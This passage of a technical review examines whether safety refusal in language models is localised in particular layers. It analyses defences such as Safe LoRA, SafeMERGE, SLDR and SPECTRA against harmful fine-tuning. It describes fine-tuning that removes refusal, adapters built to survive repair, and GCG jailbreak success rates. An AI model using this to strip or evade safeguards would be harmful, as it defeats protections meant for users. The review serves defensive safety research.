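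Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to finance. But its answers to a standard set of harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment, and Rao and colleagues concluded that emergent misalignment leaves answers to harmful questions largely unaffected.

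One small adapter can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly while mostly sparing its refusal. A broad change does not show that the adapter reached the place where the model's values are stored. The result also depended on superficial features of the data. When trained on good advice, the model at first seemed to recover almost immediately and then to resist becoming misaligned again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

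### What pattern would support localisation?

Selective training could still provide evidence of location if researchers compared many positions. They could divide a model into windows of equal size, train each one separately with a method that suits it, and record the smallest update that removes refusal. If refusal depended especially on layers 8 to 11, for example, training those layers should remove it with a much smaller update than training other windows. Similar update sizes across all windows would give no reason to single out any layers.

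Lee and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because they trained small groups of layers only at the two ends of the model. Training a small group of middle layers might have taken far fewer examples. Their results do show that refusal can be removed without changing the middle layers.

Even if one window of layers clearly needs the smallest update, the reason could be that those layers have more leverage or are easier to train in general. The researchers would therefore need to train the same windows on an unrelated change of similar difficulty, such as always answering in a particular format. If the same layers needed the smallest update for that change too, the result would not be specific to refusal. The researchers would have to make this comparison within each model because models differ so much.

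The location should also stay the same when researchers use different harmful examples or a different measure of safety. The reversal in Qwen2.5-14B, where one end removed more refusals and the other produced more harm, shows that this requirement is hard to meet.

OLMo-2-13B kept nearly all its refusals when only its last layer was fine-tuned, which might mean that earlier layers determine whether the model refuses. To support that interpretation, researchers would have to show that fine-tuning the last layer on the same amount of data can produce some other change in behaviour as large as removing the refusals would have been.

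## Does restoring or constraining chosen layers show that safety was there?

Some defences let every layer change during fine-tuning but limit how much, and others repair the model afterwards. Many act only on selected layers or weights, but their success doesn't by itself show that safety is located there. Control experiments have given mixed results on whether the choice of layers matters. Even when it does, the best place to repair a damaged model may not be where the original model computes refusal.

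### Which layers should a penalty protect?

Freezing is the extreme case of a penalty on change. Suppose a provider minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) + \sum_l \lambda_l \lVert \Delta W_l \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the customer's data and $\lambda_l$ is the price of changing layer $l$. A price of zero leaves the layer free, and an unlimited price freezes it. To set the prices, the provider needs to know which layers matter most for safety.

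Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One is the score used by their own repair method, SLDR, and the other three come from Panacea, Targeted Vaccine and Surgery, which are defences against harmful fine-tuning.

| Method | What the ranking measures | Five highest-ranked layers |
|---|---|---|
| SLDR | Change in refusals when the layer's weights are scaled | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
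| Panacea | Size of a weight perturbation optimised to make harmful data harder to fit | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| Targeted Vaccine | Size of the gradient that harmful data produces at the layer | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
| Surgery | A statistic of the layer's attention heads | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

SLDR's top five layers include two of Panacea's top five and none of Targeted Vaccine's or Surgery's. Two random sets of five layers would share at least two about one time in six. Among the top ten layers, SLDR shares four with Panacea, four with Targeted Vaccine and two with Surgery, while random sets would share 3.1 on average. The other three rankings therefore agree with SLDR's little better than chance. The methods measure different things, so their rankings can differ without contradicting each other, but a provider would protect quite different layers depending on which method it used.

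### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA, a defence for models fine-tuned with adapters, selects layers after training by looking at the update itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of its base model,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

calculated separately for each layer. They treat $V$ as a record of what alignment changed. From it they build a matrix that projects any update onto the directions $V$ covers, and a faster approximation:

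$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

The method then compares the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ with its projected version:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, so $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method replaces the layer's update with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise it keeps the update. Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that updates pointing away from $V$ cause the loss of safety.

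The score doesn't distinguish updates that strengthen alignment from updates that undo it. The numerator is proportional to $\lVert V^\top \Delta W\rVert_F^2$, which is never negative, and reversing the sign of $\Delta W$ leaves $s$ unchanged. With the exact projection $\hat{C}$, an update of $-V$ would turn the aligned layer back into the base layer, yet it scores 1, the maximum, so the method leaves it unchanged. A low score means that fine-tuning moved the layer in directions that alignment had used little. Those changes might damage safety, but the formula doesn't show that they do.

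The method worked well. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples and then applied the faster version. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers 1.055 on average for harmfulness, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The best balance between safety and usefulness required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

These small shares could mean that the damage is concentrated in a few layers. But projection also makes an update smaller. For the exact version, the score is simply the share of the update's length that survives:

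$$s = \frac{\lVert \hat{C}\,\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}.$$

The update to a layer that scores 0.3 therefore becomes 70% shorter. Safe LoRA might restore refusal by cancelling most of the fine-tuning in the selected layers, regardless of which directions it keeps.

### Shrinking the update by the same amount

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B. They projected the updates in a similar way, though with a different scaling of $C$, which left 8 to 17% of the update's length. As a control, they shortened each matrix's update by the same amount but kept its direction. They applied both methods to two ordinary harmful fine-tunes and two designed to survive the removal of an update's largest components, a repair described below. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models refused.

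| Fine-tune | No repair | Projecting every matrix | Equal shrinking | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all matrices | 0.00 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Ordinary, attention only | 0.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Resistant, evenly spread | 0.00 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.44–0.78 |
| Resistant, largest parts avoided | 0.02–0.06 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |

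On the ordinary fine-tunes, projection restored clearly more refusal than shrinking did, so the directions in $V$ contain useful information about the damage. But shrinking alone also restored a good deal of refusal. Without the shrinking comparison, all of projection's improvement over no repair would seem to come from the directions.

On the resistant updates, projection did no better than shrinking. This is weaker evidence against the importance of the directions than it seems, because both repairs restored refusal to about its original level, leaving no room for a difference. The evenly spread update also started at little more than a third the length of an ordinary one, so very little of it remained after shrinking. A milder repair that left refusal well below its original level would better test whether direction matters for these updates.

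The random projection is also inconclusive because it left 42 to 46% of the update's length in place, which could explain its poor results on the ordinary fine-tunes.

Selecting layers didn't help in this test. With a threshold of 0.5, which projects only the matrices whose updates deviate most from $V$, the models fine-tuned in the ordinary way refused at most 4% of requests. With a threshold of 0.7, they refused 52 to 80% in one case and 6 to 12% in the other. Refusal returned reliably in both cases only with every matrix projected. Hsu and colleagues needed to project far fewer layers, but they studied different models and adapters, so the damage may have been more concentrated in those models.

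Even the advantage over shrinking can't be attributed to safety alone, because $V$ contains everything that changed between the base model and the aligned one, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To separate safety from the other changes, one could build $V$ from two models that differ only in their safety training and see whether the advantage grows.

### Removing the largest components

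Another repair looks for structure inside the update without choosing any layers. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple components,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

a form called the singular value decomposition. Each component reads one direction of the layer's input, $v_j$, and writes to one direction of its output, $u_j$. The number $\sigma_j$ gives its strength, and $\sigma_j^2$ its share of the update's total "energy", or squared length. The adapters in this experiment allowed at most 16 components per matrix.

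Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest components from every matrix they had fine-tuned. After short fine-tuning of the attention parts, this restored refusal to 76–100% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 100% in Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models did not refuse more harmless requests as a result. Removing two random directions never brought refusal above 26%.

Removing random components is a weak control, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In these fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the two strongest components held about two thirds of the update's energy, while two picked at random from the 16 would hold an eighth on average. The repair may have worked because it removed most of the update, as shrinking the update also does.

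Longer training made the repair less effective. In tests where all the main weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B could change, refusal after the repair fell from 85% for the shortest training to 34% for the longest. The reason was not that the update had become more evenly spread, because the two strongest components' share of the energy rose from 50% to 61%. But the whole update became more than three times as long. If the removed components hold a share $e$ of the energy, the remaining part has length

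$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\sqrt{1-e}.$$

Using the average values, this is about 0.14 after the shortest training and 0.44 after the longest. The part of the update that remained after the repair was therefore about as large by the end of training as the whole update had been partway through.

Size is only part of the explanation, though, because what an update changes also matters. Lee and colleagues also trained an update whose energy was spread almost evenly over its components. Removing the top two components left a remainder of about 0.21, yet the model still refused nothing. After ordinary training of intermediate length, the remainder was larger, at about 0.30, but the model refused 71% of requests.

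A provider could remove more components, but would have trouble knowing how many. When Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary data, removing the top four components restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine runs, though removing one was sometimes enough. Neither the top two components' share of the energy nor a measure of how evenly the energy was spread predicted the number needed. A warning system based on the evenness measure caught only three of 14 failed repairs.

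Removing components also undoes some of the customer's gains from fine-tuning, though how much depends on the measure. In the mixed-data runs, removing the fewest components needed to restore refusal left the models with 98% of their improvement in predicting correct answers, but only 28% of their improvement in word overlap when they wrote answers themselves.

This repair shows that damage can be concentrated in a few directions but spread over many layers. A search for damaged layers could miss such damage because each layer would contain only a small part of it.

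### Merging and resetting weights

SafeMERGE uses the same score as Safe LoRA to select layers but replaces their contents differently. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, first train a separate safe adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Where a fine-tuned layer's score falls below the threshold, they mix the two updates:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

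They describe low-scoring updates as orthogonal or opposed to the direction of safety. Only "orthogonal" is right, because an update and its opposite get the same score.

The table shows the share of answers rated unsafe on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | After Safe LoRA | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
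| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, and in three of the four models it made the answers safer than they had been before fine-tuning. A repair that only undid damage could not be expected to do this, so the safe adapter must have added safety of its own. SafeMERGE's advantage over Safe LoRA supports this conclusion. The two methods rank layers by the same score, so most of the advantage probably comes from what SafeMERGE puts into the selected layers.

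Djuhera and colleagues tested a different way of selecting layers. When they used the Euclidean distance between the updates instead of the angle, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 17.4% of requests rather than 8.8%, and its mathematics accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 42.1%. Selection therefore matters a great deal for preserving the customer's task, but its effect on safety is harder to judge because the two rules may have merged different numbers of layers. Raising the threshold, which merges more layers, steadily improved safety but reduced task performance. If the damage were confined to a small set of layers, the safety improvement should level off once the merge covered them.

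NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment) makes smaller replacements. It builds a reference model with stronger safety features, uses it to identify safety-critical neurons, and copies over only those that fine-tuning has changed substantially. When Li, Su and colleagues compared methods for finding safety regions, the region NLSR found varied more with the dataset than any other method's. If regions found from different datasets work equally well for NLSR's repairs, many sets of neurons can repair the model and none is the only location of refusal.

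A reset is the most direct way to undo damage. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, return selected weights to their exact values in the aligned model. They measure the mismatch $J$ between the two models in an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests, using a small set of such requests. In outline, a weight qualifies for a reset if

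$$(w_{\text{aligned}} - w_{\text{fine-tuned}})\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} < 0,$$

which means that a small step towards its old value would reduce the mismatch. They then reverse some of the resets to protect the customer's task. Across 125 fine-tuned models, the share of harmful questions answered fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.93%.

Resetting enough weights will always restore safety, since resetting all of them gives back the original model. The useful measure is how few resets a selection method needs compared with other methods. Here the method uses information about both the safety damage and the task, so the small loss in task performance shows that the damage can be largely separated from what the model learned for the task, wherever in the network the chosen weights are.

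### Retraining two layers

SLDR, published in October 2026, limits the repair to two layers. Zhang and colleagues score each layer's sensitivity as LARF does, by how scaling its weights changes refusals of harmless questions, but they keep the sign. A positive score means that strengthening the layer increases refusal, and a negative score means that it reduces refusal. They then train a recovery adapter on the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using a hundred harmful requests with safe answers.

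In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score was +200 at layer 13 and the lowest was −185 at the adjacent layer 12. LARF also selected layer 13. SLDR searched all 32 layers, so LARF's result was not due to skipping the lowest ones.

The signs of these scores count against the idea that safety layers form a block in which every layer strengthens refusal. Layer 10 scored +180, while layers 8 and 12 scored −170 and −185. All three fall within layers 6 to 12, the published range of safety layers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a closely related model. If that model behaves similarly, multiplying the whole range by one constant strengthens both layers that promote refusal and layers that reduce it.

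As a repair, SLDR was very effective. On the film-review task, with between 0 and 20% harmful examples mixed in, it reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08% and left accuracy on the reviews almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also tried other layers on two further models:

| Layers retrained | Unsafe answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
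| Lowest-scoring layer | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring layer | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers, excluding both | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that selecting both layers is essential. In Mistral, retraining other layers removed almost all the unsafe answers, and the difference from SLDR was one answer in a thousand. In Qwen2.5 the difference was seven in a thousand, which may be real but is small compared with the effect of retraining at all. The comparison shows that a successful repair can leave both selected layers unchanged, but it doesn't establish that any two layers would work, because "other layers" may have included more than two.

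Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores on the original aligned model, before any malicious fine-tuning, so the scores measure how that model responds to scaling. They don't show that fine-tuning had damaged these layers either, though Zhang and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring layer as the one most prone to corruption under such fine-tuning.

SLDR also depends on a router, which turns on the recovery adapter only for requests that look harmful. The router compares the internal state at the highest-scoring layer with the states for known harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy at sorting news articles by topic was 84.3% with the router and 72.7% when the adapter was always on. Retraining only two layers therefore interfered with the task, and the router prevented most of the interference by keeping the adapter off.

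### The refusal direction can move to another layer

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026), Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues studied where a repair acts and where the damage came from in five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They located the refusal direction in each model, and in the aligned model it was built from, by testing which candidate direction had the strongest effect on refusal.

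| Fine-tuned model | Layer in the aligned model | Layer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 14 | 13 |
| Llama 2, law | 14 | 12 |
| Llama 2, finance | 14 | 12 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 31 | 21 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 31 | 31 |

The layer changed in four of the five models. A shift of one or two layers could be an accident of how the layer was selected, since neighbouring layers contain similar directions and may score almost equally. The shift of ten layers in the medical Gemma model is harder to explain that way. A provider who chose a layer in the original model might therefore be monitoring or repairing the wrong one after fine-tuning.

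Their repair, SPECTRA, adds the aligned model's refusal direction to the fine-tuned model's weights. If $r$ is that direction and $W$ a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests, so the change should have little effect on harmless ones.

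To choose the layer, Chhabra and colleagues tried a simpler version without $\Pi$ on the medical Llama 2 model. They tested it with GCG, a jailbreak that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. The attack succeeded on 31% of requests with no repair, 20% with the direction added at layer 14 and 4% with it added at layer 13. The choice of layer mattered, even between neighbours. But they compared only these two layers, at one strength, so the result can't show that layer 13 is the best in the network.

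They then asked why the fine-tuned model wrote less to the refusal direction at layer 13. Let $W_1$ and $x_1$ be the layer's output weights and their input in the aligned model, and $W_2$ and $x_2$ the same in the fine-tuned one. The loss splits into two parts:

$$r\cdot(W_1x_1 - W_2x_2) = \underbrace{r\cdot(W_1-W_2)\,x_2}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{r\cdot W_1(x_1-x_2)}_{\text{changed inputs}}.$$

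Layer 13 had lost roughly a quarter of its output along the direction, almost entirely because earlier layers were sending it a weaker signal rather than because its own weights had changed. Repairing layer 13 therefore compensated for damage in earlier layers. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a repair can work at a different layer from the one fine-tuning damaged.

The full method cut GCG's success rate from 36% to 0% and from 66% to 1% in the two Gemma models, but only from 62% to 47% in the Llama 2 model fine-tuned for finance. It changed the refusal rate on harmless instructions by at most 1.3 percentage points. In the same comparison, SafeMERGE raised that rate by 11 to 19 points, so some of its safety may come with over-refusal.

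Restoring a single direction is not always enough to restore refusal. After harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues copied in the original model's full state at layer 26, which restored refusal on 95% of requests. Copying only the main direction of the difference between the original and fine-tuned states restored it on 3%. In OLMo-2-13B, both methods restored refusal on 100% of requests at layer 22. The damage to Llama-3.1-8B seems to involve several directions, at least at the layer they tested.

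### Repairs that change no weights

Refusal can also return without any change to the damaged weights. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a separate classifier that sends harmful prompts to a refusal. The classifier is built for each fine-tuned model from the changes in that model's internal states, and it reduced harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%.

Guo and colleagues partly restored refusal just by adding a fixed prefix. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B damaged by fine-tuning on harmless data, the prefix lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 85.7% to 34.9%. In a version with more extensive safety training, it lowered the share from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that the prefix contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had the representations it needed to refuse.

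They also found that training on 10 safety examples completely undid the effect of 100 harmless ones, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. This quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had left most of what refusal requires in place. It also means that successfully repairing a set of layers is weak evidence of where refusal is located, because if 10 examples can restore refusal, many different sets of layers may be able to learn it from 100.

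### What a repair can locate

Refusal can be produced in one layer, damaged in another and repaired in a third. In the four-layer model, which needs a total of 3 to refuse, layer 2 supplied the whole score of 5 and layer 4 learned to add −4. Resetting layer 4 restores refusal and shows correctly which layer was damaged, but layer 2 still produces the score. Training layer 1 to add 4 works just as well, although layer 1 played no part in the refusal or the damage.

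Repairs that undo changes are more informative than repairs that add something new. Let $\theta$ be the weights before fine-tuning, $\Delta$ the whole fine-tuning update, and $\Delta_S$ the part of it in layers $S$. Resetting $S$ gives the weights $\theta + \Delta - \Delta_S$. If the model then refuses again, the changes in $S$ were necessary for the loss of refusal, given the changes everywhere else. SafeMERGE, SLDR and SPECTRA add new content, so their success shows that the chosen layers can influence refusal, which selective training also shows.

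Resetting a layer can restore refusal even if other layers are also damaged. Suppose that layers 3 and 4 each learn to add −1.5, so that the total falls from 5 to 2. Resetting either one raises the total to 3.5 and restores refusal. An experimenter who tried only one of these layers would attribute all the damage to it.

A better experiment would divide the network into equal groups of layers and undo the update in one group at a time. Because the groups' updates may differ in length, the experimenter should also compare the groups after removing the same length of update from each. If undoing one group's update restores far more refusal than undoing any other's, that group contains the important damage from this fine-tuning run. Repeating the test on models fine-tuned with different data, or with some layers frozen, would show whether the damage stays in the same place. Finding where the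 aligned model computes refusal would still require experiments on the aligned model.
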